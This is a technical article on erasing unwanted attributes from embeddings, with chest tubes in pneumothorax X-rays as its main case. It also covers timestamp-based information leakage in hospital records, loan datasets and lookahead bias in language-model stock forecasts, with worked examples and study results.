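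A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average embedding, so if two groups have the same average embedding, the probe gives them the same average score. Belrose and colleagues prove that the probe then cannot achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss function, including the usual ones. If the average embeddings differ, some linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

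LEACE changes an embedding *h* to

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*<sup>+</sup>*PW*(*h* − μ).

As in the certified removal for ECG embeddings, μ is the overall average, and *W* and *W*<sup>+</sup> convert to whitened coordinates and back. Here *P* isolates the direction that separates the two whitened group averages. Of all linear corrections that make the two group averages equal, this one changes the embeddings least in average squared distance.

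Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so whitening changes nothing. The average embedding is (0.4, 0.3) for images with a tube and (−0.4, −0.3) for an equal number of images without one. The difference between these averages is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. An image at (1, 0.5) extends 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1 in that direction. LEACE subtracts 1.1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.88, 0.66) from the image's embedding, which leaves (0.12, −0.16). The same operation moves both group averages to (0, 0).

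### Why a probe at chance can mislead

A common check is to train a linear probe on the erased embeddings and see whether its AUROC is close to 0.5. On the data used to fit LEACE, a fully trained linear probe gives every image the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 and only confirms that the erasure was computed correctly.

The estimated direction is slightly wrong for new patients, so some of the difference between the groups remains. He and colleagues estimate the squared distance left between the averages at about (*d* − 1)/(*np*(1 − *p*)), in units of the spread within a group, where *d* is the length of the embedding, *n* is the number of fitting images and *p* is the share with the variable. With 768 numbers and about 11,000 images, 7.4% of them with a tube, the result is about 1. At that distance, a linear probe could in theory reach an AUROC of 0.76, but a real one would do worse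 because it must learn the direction from its own data.

Nonlinear probes can also detect tubes when images with and without them have the same average. For example, if half the images with tubes have the value −1 and half have +1, while all images without tubes have 0, both groups average 0. A linear probe is no better than guessing, but a probe that squares the value is always right.

He and colleagues measured each of these effects on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. After LEACE, linear probes scored 0.5 on the fitting data and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new people, averaged over attributes for each encoder. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

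Retraining the head can also undo some of the benefit of erasure. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from embeddings of short biographies and measured how much more often a head predicted the right profession for one gender than for the other. This gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but retraining the head on the erased embeddings raised it to 0.158.

### What the diagnosis alone reveals

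He and colleagues ran their medical test on CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which experts had outlined each pneumothorax and chest tube.

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 |

The diagnosis predicts whether an image shows a tube well even without an embedding. Let β be the share of images with a tube that show a pneumothorax, minus the same share among images without a tube. This is 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77. Ranking images by the diagnosis alone detects the tube with an AUROC of 0.5 + |β|/2, or 0.886. This is the formula from the two-device example, with the diagnosis as the score.

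If the embedding adds nothing to what the diagnosis reveals, no probe can score above 0.886. A higher score would therefore prove that the embedding leaks extra information, but a lower one doesn't rule this out, because the probe may rank images badly across the two diagnoses and still recognise tubes well within each.

He and colleagues use the conditional AUROC to measure what the embedding adds to the diagnosis. It compares images with and without a tube only if they share a diagnosis, much as the liver study compared only patients imaged on the same scanner. The conditional AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two diagnoses, weighted by their numbers of pairs. Knowing the diagnosis gives no advantage in these comparisons, so 0.5 means that the probe found nothing beyond the diagnosis.

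Each test set had 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax and 3,174 with neither, which form about 108,000 pairs. The images with a pneumothorax form about 98,000 pairs. More than half of the weight in the conditional AUROC therefore comes from pairs that include one of those 34 images.

### Why both kinds of equality cannot hold

LEACE makes the average embedding the same with and without a tube across all patients. To keep linear probes from detecting the tube when they are also given the diagnosis, the averages must be equal within each diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that when tube and diagnosis are associated, no embedding can meet both conditions and still be useful to a linear head that predicts the diagnosis.

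1. Suppose the averages are equal within each diagnosis. Take any linear score, and let *g*<sub>1</sub> be its average for images with a pneumothorax and *g*<sub>0</sub> its average for those without.
2. Let π<sub>1</sub> be the share of images with a tube that show a pneumothorax. Because the tube makes no difference within a diagnosis, the average score of images with a tube is *g*<sub>0</sub> + π<sub>1</sub>(*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>0</sub>).
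3. Let π<sub>0</sub> be the same share among images without a tube. Their average score is *g*<sub>0</sub> + π<sub>0</sub>(*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>0</sub>).
4. The difference between these averages is (π<sub>1</sub> − π<sub>0</sub>)(*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>0</sub>), which is β(*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>0</sub>).
5. If the overall averages are also equal, this difference is zero. Since β is not zero, *g*<sub>1</sub> must equal *g*<sub>0</sub>.

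Every linear score then has the same average for ill and healthy patients, so a linear head can do no better than a constant guess. An eraser that keeps a linear signal of the diagnosis cannot meet both conditions.

He and colleagues therefore propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which no longer requires equality over all patients. It uses the LEACE formula, but *P* now isolates the differences between images with and without a tube within each diagnosis. These differences span at most two directions. The hospital can apply the same correction to any new embedding without knowing the diagnosis or whether there is a tube.

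In a hypothetical set of 200 images, half show a tube. A pneumothorax appears in 80 of the images with a tube and 20 of those without, so β is 0.6. The embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for a pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for a tube and 0 otherwise. Apart from scale and a constant, LEACE leaves only the first number minus 0.6 times the second, while TC-LEACE leaves only the first number.

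| Images | Count | Embedding | Score left by LEACE | Score left by TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and tube | 80 | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Pneumothorax only | 20 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Tube only | 20 | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Neither | 80 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

After LEACE, images with and without a tube both average 0.2. But within each diagnosis, the images with a tube are 0.6 lower, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can still detect the tube. LEACE also shrinks the gap between treated pneumothoraces and images with neither a tube nor a pneumothorax from 1 to 0.4.

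Real scores vary from image to image. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to every score, the AUROCs are as follows:

| What the score should detect | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Tube, over all images | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.50 |

An audit over all images would prefer LEACE, even though it is the one that leaks something beyond the diagnosis.

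Most of LEACE's loss in detecting pneumothorax comes from the 6,400 of 10,000 pairs that compare an image of a treated pneumothorax with an image showing neither pneumothorax nor treatment. He and colleagues derive a formula for the drop in AUROC on these pairs. If ill and healthy patients were Δ standard deviations apart before erasure, the AUROC falls from Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, Δ is 2 and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.71. A hospital can use the formula to estimate the drop before it erases anything.

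### Results on chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested both erasers on embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. They used separate groups of patients to fit the erasers, train the probes and test the results. The table gives AUROCs. The first two rows show results for either a linear probe or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
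|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, over all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. When the researchers shuffled the tube labels to measure the noise in this test, the score stayed below about 0.58. LEACE would nonetheless have passed two common audits. A linear probe scored 0.5 on the fitting data, and the best probe over all images scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886.

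The linear head lost 0.176 with LEACE and 0.042 with TC-LEACE, so the new target avoided about three quarters of the loss. Pairs in which only one member had a tube accounted for 0.128 of LEACE's loss, or 73%, compared with the 0.146 that the formula had predicted.

When the head was a small neural network, performance fell by only 0.021, even with LEACE. Recipients can therefore avoid most of the loss by using a nonlinear head. But a nonlinear probe recovers the tube just as easily, so neither eraser offers much protection against someone willing to train such a probe.

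The other two encoders gave similar results. After LEACE, neural network probes detected tubes within a diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.723 for DINOv2 and 0.731 for BiomedCLIP, a medical encoder trained on images and text. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear head's loss for both.

Some of the remaining linear leakage could have been sampling error, so He and colleagues also fitted the erasers to the same embeddings the hospital would release. Linear probes still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. Part of LEACE's leakage therefore comes from the method itself, as the proof implies. In this setting, neural networks also scored somewhat lower after TC-LEACE (0.655) than after LEACE (0.740).

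A third method, orthogonalisation, made matters worse. Other researchers had proposed it for chest X-ray embeddings. It subtracts the average difference between the two groups from the embedding of each image with a tube. In the small example, the first number averages 0.8 with a tube and 0.2 without, so the method subtracts 0.6 from that number for every image with a tube. This gives the same scores as the LEACE column, including a gap of 0.6 within each diagnosis, where there had been none. On the real embeddings, orthogonalisation raised the neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP.

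A developer worried about the shortcut needs to know whether erasure helps find patients with an untreated pneumothorax. The figures from He and colleagues allow a comparison of treated and untreated pneumothoraces, each against images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.

| Linear head | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated pneumothorax | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Untreated pneumothorax | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

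The original head did better on treated patients, as expected if it relied partly on tubes. TC-LEACE roughly halved the gap, but only by lowering the scores for both groups. Neither eraser improved detection of untreated patients, so equal performance across the two groups would be a poor goal here.

### Results on 85 pairs of face attributes

A single hospital provides only one value of β, so He and colleagues varied the association using pairs of CelebA attributes, with one attribute as the task and the other as the private variable. They chose 100 pairs in advance and kept the 85 that had enough images for every combination of the two attributes. β ranged from zero for narrow eyes and sideburns to 0.684 for smiling and high cheekbones. The embeddings came from four general-purpose encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE).

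LEACE left most of the leakage. The average conditional AUROC afterwards was 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the encoder, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over guessing remained. Most of that remaining advantage came from neural network probes. With CLIP, a linear probe that knew the task label scored 0.579 on average and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest association.

Erasure reduced the AUROC of linear heads only slightly on average, because most pairs of label and private attribute were weakly associated. Image pairs that differed in the private attribute contributed an AUROC loss of 0.011 to 0.014 overall, and 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of label-attribute pairs with the strongest association. The formula predicted these losses from the original embeddings with an average error of about 0.003.

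TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of this loss in the third of pairs with the strongest association, made almost no difference in the middle third and did slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third. It removes up to two directions instead of one, which does slight harm, and there is little to gain when β is near zero. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not significant in the planned test after correction for multiple comparisons. TC-LEACE is therefore worth considering mainly when the association is strong.

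### Keeping the task signal with SPLINCE

Another way to limit the damage from erasure is to protect the task signal explicitly. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes a method for this, now known as SPLINCE. Like LEACE, it removes all covariance between the embedding and the unwanted variable, but it also keeps the covariance between the embedding and the task label unchanged.

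SPLINCE resolves the conflict no better than LEACE if the linear head is retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Holstege and colleagues prove that such a head makes the same predictions after either method. Both discard the same direction, so the same set of linear scores remains available, and retraining finds the best one. In the small example, the best score is still the first number minus 0.6 times the second. On the chest X-rays, the AUROCs of linear models retrained after the two methods differed by at most 0.009.

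SPLINCE can help when the head is regularised or left unchanged. Holstege and colleagues tested it with an unchanged head on language models, where retraining the last layer is often impractical. They erased occupational stereotypes, such as the link between plumbers and men, while trying to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in a word's factual gender score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0 before erasure, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE. In two Llama 2 models, SPLINCE raised this multiplier well above its original value, so preserving the covariance does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same.

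The proof about equal averages also applies to SPLINCE. Because SPLINCE keeps the linear task signal and equalises the averages over all patients, the averages must still differ within at least one diagnosis.

### Nonlinear erasure

Nonlinear methods try to make the embedding statistically independent of the unwanted variable, so that no probe of any kind can recover it. Two recent ones use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can be estimated as

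HSIC = trace(*KHLH*)/*n*<sup>2</sup>.

*K* contains the similarity between each pair of embeddings, *L* contains the similarity between their labels, and *H* centres both. The value is high when similar embeddings tend to share a label. With suitable similarity measures and unlimited data, it is zero only if the embedding and the label are independent.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reduce HSIC in many small steps. Each step trains a small network to weaken the embedding's dependence on the unwanted variable while preserving its dependence on the original embedding and, if available, the task label. On text embeddings, this reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to about chance, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 percentage points higher. Task information was easier to preserve with task labels,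 and harder to preserve as the researchers strengthened the association between the task and the unwanted variable. Chest tubes have this kind of strong association with the task.

Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder whose decoder receives the unwanted variable separately, so the compressed version does not need to contain it. A penalty on HSIC further discourages the compressed version from encoding that variable. On the biographies, this method kept profession accuracy at about 74% when a probe's accuracy for gender was close to chance, compared with 56% for Obliviator without profession labels and 61% with them.

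Simai and colleagues' guarantee requires everything worth keeping to be independent of the erased variable. Their simulations suggest that small violations do little damage, but a pneumothorax and its treatment are far from independent. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a function that erases a variable perfectly, but it requires knowing the distribution of the embeddings, which is hard to estimate from few examples. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every nonlinear probe from recovering a variable, without destroying useful information, is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

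Even perfect independence would not solve the privacy problem, to which He and colleagues extend their proof. If β is not zero and the embedding is independent of the tube over all patients, any score that carries information about the diagnosis must also depend on the tube within a diagnosis. Independence can fail to protect privacy even when β is zero. Suppose diagnosis and tube are like two fair coin tosses, and the embedding records only whether they match. The embedding alone reveals nothing about the tube, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work out with certainty whether the patient has a tube.

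The X-ray case requires a nonlinear eraser that works within each diagnosis, which He and colleagues do not provide. Until such a method exists, they recommend access restrictions and data-use agreements if recipients might train nonlinear probes.

### The cost of two sets of labels

LEACE requires labels showing which fitting images contain a tube. TC-LEACE also requires the diagnosis for each of those images, and enough examples of all four combinations of tube and diagnosis. It is limited by the rarest combination, which in CANDID-PTX was a tube without pneumothorax. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in a 768-dimensional embedding from only about 100 such images.

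The results reflect this. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the linear probe detected tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). Among patients with a pneumothorax, for whom there were many examples, the probe did slightly worse after TC-LEACE (0.594 against 0.604). Fitting the eraser to the released embeddings themselves reduced the leakage, but a hospital would then need both labels for every image it releases.

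Reliable tube labels are also scarce. Pedersen and colleagues relied on automatic drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax. Of the five images they examined in detail, three showed a drain but were labelled "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but such mistakes matter most in the rarest combination of drain and pneumothorax status. An eraser fitted to wrong labels would equalise the averages of the wrong groups, and an audit that used the same labels might not detect the error.

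## Patient records and text: information from after the event

A radiologist can see a chest tube in an X-ray, but an entry made in a hospital record after a patient's death can look exactly like one made on the day of admission. Only the timing differs, and a single entry can have several timestamps.

### Three times for one entry

The event time is when something happened to the patient. The recording time is when somebody entered it into the hospital's system. The availability time is when a model running in the hospital could first have used it. A prediction may use an entry only after the entry's availability time.

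Information can enter a patient's record long after the observation or sample it comes from. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a practical guide, describes a nurse who enters an observation at 10:13 and dates it 8:20. It also says that a positive blood culture often reaches the system more than a day after the nurse took the sample.

This invented hospital stay extends an example in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A patient arrives with abdominal pain at 10:00 on Monday, and a model must predict at 10:00 on Tuesday whether the patient will die in hospital. The pain turns out to be appendicitis. The patient goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies on Thursday.

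| Entry | Event | Recording | Availability | Usable at 10:00 on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Monday 10:00 | Monday 10:15 | Monday 10:15 | yes |
| Nurse's observation | Tuesday 8:20 | Tuesday 10:13 | Tuesday 10:13 | no |
| Bacteria in a blood sample | Monday 11:00 | Tuesday 15:00 | Tuesday 16:00, after a final check | no |
| Diagnosis code for cardiac arrest | Thursday 3:00 | the next Monday | the next Wednesday, when the hospital finalises its codes | no |

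Hospitals use codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for billing. Research databases often attach these codes to an admission without giving a time. If a program then dates the codes to the start of the admission, a patient admitted on Monday who has a cardiac arrest on Thursday will appear to have had it on Monday.

An encoder for hospital records usually converts each entry into one or more tokens and computes the embedding from the sequence. Suppose a simple encoder averages the learned vectors of 100 tokens. Adding a token for cardiac arrest, with vector *v*, changes the average from *m* to *m* + (*v* − *m*)/101. The shift is small, but it points in nearly the same direction for every patient with that code, so a linear head can detect it by giving that direction a large weight. Someone who receives only the embeddings has no separate cardiac arrest column to delete.

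Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, avoid using information from after the event. They leave out ICD codes, place each laboratory result at the time it became available, and cut every record off at 24 hours before computing the embedding for a linear head.

The guide recommends using availability times for a model's inputs but event times for an outcome derived from laboratory results. If an infection started on Monday but the label starts with Tuesday's result, the hours in between are wrongly labelled as free of infection.

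### Predicting death from discharge codes

To show how much discharge codes reveal, Ramadan and colleagues trained classifiers on those codes alone to predict which patients died during the admission (2.0% did). They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for boosted decision trees and 0.971 for a random forest.

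No test patient appeared in the training data, but a group-held-out split cannot expose either this leak or a model's reliance on chest tubes.

In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, enough to raise a 1% risk to 69%. Brain death multiplied them by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. A less obvious clue was the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, which ranked 17th in importance for the boosted trees. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff document minor problems when a patient is fairly stable, so such a code may indicate survival. Deleting only the codes obviously linked to death would leave clues like this in the data.

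They also reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, taking the most cited per year first. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used ICD codes as inputs, which the documentation of both databases warns against.

Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the models without the codes, so the review does not show how much the codes inflated those 37 results. Leakage may not account for the whole 0.976, because some codes describe long-standing conditions such as diabetes, which doctors often know about at admission. Many billing records flag conditions that were present on admission, but the flag doesn't solve the problem, because coders add it after they have assigned the codes.

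### Total length of stay

Removing diagnosis codes is not enough if another field contains later information. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, found such a field in their own earlier work. Their model represents an intensive-care stay as a graph. A central visit node links to nodes for vital signs and laboratory tests, and each link records a measured value and its time. After 48 hours, the model uses the visit node's embedding to predict whether the patient will die later in hospital.

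Besides age and sex, the visit node contained the total length of the intensive-care stay. At hour 48, a total of 50 hours shows that the patient will leave intensive care two hours later. Limiting the measurements to the first 48 hours did not remove the total, because it was a fixed property of the visit and had no timestamp.

Removing the leak lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.834, and from 0.840 to 0.820 in a simpler version of the model. The corrected runs also rescaled the other visit features, so these differences do not measure the leak's effect exactly.

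Uddin and colleagues then redesigned the inputs so that each node specifies which vital sign or test it represents and has its own scaling. The new model reached 0.878 to 0.900 on three groups of patients from the same hospital and 0.809 on 205 other hospitals. It scored higher without the leak than the old model had with it, although the test patients differed. Gradient-boosted trees still beat it by 0.007 to 0.011 at the original hospital. The old model had seemed to outperform simple methods partly because the logistic regression it was compared with was badly constructed.

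### Notes dated before anyone wrote them

Some timing errors make almost no difference. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients to generate possible continuations of a stay. They placed diagnoses at the time of discharge so that no earlier prediction could use them, but kept them in the data for the model to predict.

Each clinical note in the data carried the time of the care it described, which for 10.15% of notes was before the note was created. When Lyu and colleagues moved every note to the time when staff first filed it, the average AUROC over 44 tasks changed only from 0.8444 to 0.8434. Fitting the same model twice could produce a difference of that size.

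The check covered a simpler model that used summary tables, not TWICE itself, and the data contained only the type of each note, without its text. The result therefore gives little reassurance about an encoder that processes the text, because a note dated 8:00 but written at 14:00 can describe a collapse at noon.

### X-rays with labels from other admissions

Labels can also come from the wrong time. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, audited 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients, with labels for eight conditions. They traced the labels back to hospital codes and found that each patient's labels came from a single admission and had been copied to all of that patient's X-rays. Only 36.0% of the images had labels from their own admission, while 31.9% had labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one.

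So a patient who caught pneumonia in 2017 could have a "pneumonia" label on an X-ray from 2014. Each patient had just one set of measurements, such as heart rate and blood counts. These probably came from the same admission as the labels, so these inputs could also date from after the X-ray.

Bui and colleagues measured performance with F2, which gives recall more weight than precision. It equals 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. Labelling every image positive gives a fairly high F2, so the table includes that baseline. The values are averages over the eight conditions.

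| Labels and split | Patient measurements | RAD-DINO image embeddings | Age and earlier diagnoses | Every image positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, random split | 0.791 | not tested | not tested | 0.282 |
| Original labels, new patients | 0.280 | 0.296 | not tested | 0.282 |
| Own-admission labels, new patients | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.439 | 0.291 |

In the random split, the measurements identified the patient. A lookup table that copied the label from another X-ray with the same measurements scored 0.788, almost as high as the best trained models. On new patients, predicting from the measurements was no better than calling every image positive.

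Diagnosis codes were the strongest inputs in the corrected test. The same kind of information leaked in the mortality models, but here the codes came only from admissions that had ended before the current one began. They are therefore legitimate inputs, provided the hospital finalises its codes promptly after discharge.

Even after the dates were corrected, the "lung cancer" label covered cancer anywhere in the body, and only 14.4% of patients with the label had a cancer that began in the lung. When Bui and colleagues restricted the label to cancers that began in the lung, the AUROC of heads using RAD-DINO embeddings rose from 0.650 to 0.818.

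### Why a probe cannot settle the question

A probe that predicts the scanner from an embedding is informative because the scanner should have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Leakage from after the event is harder to detect this way because the leaked information concerns the outcome, which a good embedding should help predict anyway. For example, a probe for death during the stay may score well because the encoder captured the severity of the illness or because it received the code for cardiac arrest.

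Probing for the leaked field has the same weakness. Sicker patients tend to stay longer in intensive care, so an embedding made only from the first 48 hours should partly predict total length of stay. Only implausibly precise predictions would point to a leak.

*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* shows how similar information from before and after a diagnosis can look. A fever and a fast heartbeat can be early signs of sepsis, while a prescription for antibiotics may mean that a doctor has already recognised it. All three predict sepsis, and an embedding doesn't label which came before the diagnosis.

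The paper also describes a leak caused by how researchers choose the period to include. They may use data from admission to the onset of sepsis for patients who develop it, but data from the whole stay for patients who do not. Events that usually happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then indicate that a patient never had sepsis.

A rule that rejects suspiciously accurate predictors is unreliable even for tables with named columns. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 19 public datasets on loan defaults and bankruptcies, originally removed any column whose AUROC exceeded 0.95 on its own. In the records of the lender Bondora, this rule caught only one of the 31 columns that contained information from after the lending decision. The other 30 together predicted default with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the 46 columns available when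 the borrower applied.

The benchmark now includes a check of whether the lender could have known each column's value when scoring the application. Whoever makes this check has to know how the data arose. An auditor of embeddings must check the encoder's inputs in the same way.

### Timestamp checks

A timestamp audit lists every input to the encoder and identifies which of the three times each input's timestamp represents. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the hospital's system stored each entry. They also advise developers to fix the prediction time in advance and to publish a short statement of when each type of input becomes available.

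Stored times can be misleading. Many entries at exactly 8:00 may mean that the software filled in a scheduled time. In one example from *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a nurse completes a task at 9:12 and enters it at 11:31, but the database records 8:00. Other timestamps show the latest change, not the original entry. If an entry has no reliable time, the cautious choice is to use the end of the relevant period, such as the end of the nurse's shift, or discharge for an ICD code.

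Training labels also become available at a particular time. Liashkov and colleagues criticise a common test that trains on loans issued before 2016 and evaluates on loans issued in 2016. The outcomes of many loans from late 2015 were still unknown at the split date, like the later failures of the hard drives. PaMIR scores each application when it arrives, using only outcomes that would have been known by then. In its standard setting, a label becomes available after another 1,000 applications have arrived, or sooner in small datasets.

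### Replaying a record up to the cut-off

A replay checks whether the software respects the cut-off. The auditor computes a patient's embedding twice. One version starts from the complete record, with an instruction to stop at time *t*. The other starts from a copy that contains only what the system held at *t*. If *R* is the complete record, *R*<sub>t</sub> the copy and *f* the whole process from record to embedding, the test is

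*f*(*R*, *t*) = *f*(*R*<sub>t</sub>, *t*).

Any difference beyond rounding error shows that later information has affected the embedding. The guide recommends this comparison for data preparation, and it can be applied directly to embeddings when the encoder is frozen. It requires neither outcome labels nor a threshold for a suspiciously high AUROC.

The comparison can miss a leak if the copy itself contains information from after *t*. For example, if the database records the total length of stay under the visit's start time, a copy made by filtering timestamps will include it, and the two embeddings will match despite the leak. Using a true snapshot of the system at *t*, or embeddings that the hospital computed and saved during the stay, avoids this. MIMIC has neither for diagnosis codes because it contains only the final set, with no history of changes.

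### Planted leaks

If a leakage check never raises an alarm, the data may be clean or the check may be broken. Liashkov and colleagues therefore gave each of their eight automated checks a positive control, which recreates the leak the check should catch, and a negative control, which is a similar but harmless pattern it should ignore.

One check flags columns whose missing values reveal the outcome. The researchers wrote it after finding a dataset in which a score was missing exactly when the borrower had defaulted. The positive control is a recreation of such a column, and the test fails if the check does not flag it. The negative control is a column from Polish company accounts with a legitimate pattern of missing values.

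Another check used a dataset of small-business loans, in which loans that ran to term had lengths that were multiples of 12 months. Only 3.6% of loans with such lengths had defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the others. Loan length alone had an AUROC of 0.881, and an indicator for multiples of 12 had an AUROC of 0.932, so the old threshold of 0.95 would have missed both.

The checks also skip any dataset that is not on the computer. When the code changes, an automated run downloads seven of the 19 datasets, and another test fails if none of them load.

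PaMIR audits tables, but planted leaks would work for embeddings too. An auditor could take patients who had the outcome, insert an otherwise irrelevant code after the cut-off, and recompute their embeddings, which should stay the same. Inserting the same code before the cut-off should change them, which would confirm that the test can detect a leak. The encoder must be able to distinguish the code from others. TWICE, for example, replaces many rare codes with broader ones, so a planted code could be replaced before it reached the model. It would also be sensible to plant changes in fields without timestamps, such as the one that held the length of stay.

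Comparing embeddings before and after the change is better here than checking whether a head's AUROC rises, because a head might miss a weak trace in one training run and use it in the next.

### Outcomes in the encoder's own training data

Removing all post-event information from the input does not help if the encoder learned the outcome during training. The training text of a model trained on data up to 2023 may include both a company's July 2020 announcement and later articles about how its share price changed. Given only the announcement, the model can still produce an embedding or a forecast that reflects the price change. Finance researchers call this lookahead bias.

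This risk is lower for patient records if the encoder's training excludes the test patients, as in the study by Burkhart and colleagues. A patient's outcome usually appears only in that patient's own records, whereas thousands of articles may report a company's share price.

Public medical images are harder to keep separate from an encoder's training data. RAD-DINO's training data included 96.6% of the X-rays in the study by Bui and colleagues. The training used no diagnoses, so the encoder could not have learned the labels directly, but it might represent images from its training data unusually well. An encoder that was not trained on these X-rays scored lower (an AUROC of 0.607 against 0.677 with refined labels). The two encoders also differ in design and training method, so the gap does not measure the effect of having trained on the X-rays.

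### Asking for the outcome without the news

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test for language models that predict share prices from headlines. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure, lookahead propensity (LAP), is the total probability of the two directional answers:

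LAP = *P*<sub>up</sub> + *P*<sub>down</sub>

Because the question contains no news, a high value suggests the model is recalling something from its training. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date of the rise, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

A high LAP does not prove that recall affects forecasts made from headlines. To test that, Gao and colleagues fitted the regression

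*Y* = *a* + *bF* + *c* LAP + *d*(*F* × LAP) + error,

where *Y* is the next day's return and *F* is the forecast from the headline. If *d* is positive, forecasts predict returns better when the model recalls more about that company and day.

During the period covered by the model's training data, a one-step improvement in the forecast was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. When LAP was one standard deviation higher, this difference was 0.067 points larger, an increase of about 32%. In a second test, which predicted companies' investment from earnings-call transcripts, the corresponding increase was about 12%. The answers to the date-only question also predicted returns on their own, but only where LAP was high.

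After the training data ended in December 2023, average LAP fell almost to zero and *d* was no longer distinguishable from zero. The fall in LAP is good evidence that it measures recall. The result for *d* is weaker evidence, because an interaction is hard to detect when LAP is nearly always zero. Heavily reported events might also be easier to forecast for other reasons, which could produce a positive *d* without any recall.

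The test requires a model that can answer questions, and many text encoders cannot. An auditor could instead embed only the company's name and the date, then train a head to predict whether the price rose. The training and test data should not share dates, because the head could otherwise learn that most shares rose on a given day. If the head correctly predicted outcomes for companies and days where general trends were no guide, that would suggest the encoder had retained those outcomes.

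Hiding names and dates is an easier but incomplete defence. Gao and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which language models still recalled economic figures after the researchers masked identifying details.

### Encoders trained up to a fixed date

A more thorough remedy is to train the model only on text from before the period under test. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares two ways of scoring news to predict share returns. The clean version scores each year's news with a model trained on text up to the end of the previous year, while the biased version uses the latest model for every year's news. The table shows returns in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its variability.

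| Model | Return, clean | Return, biased | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, trained to follow instructions | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
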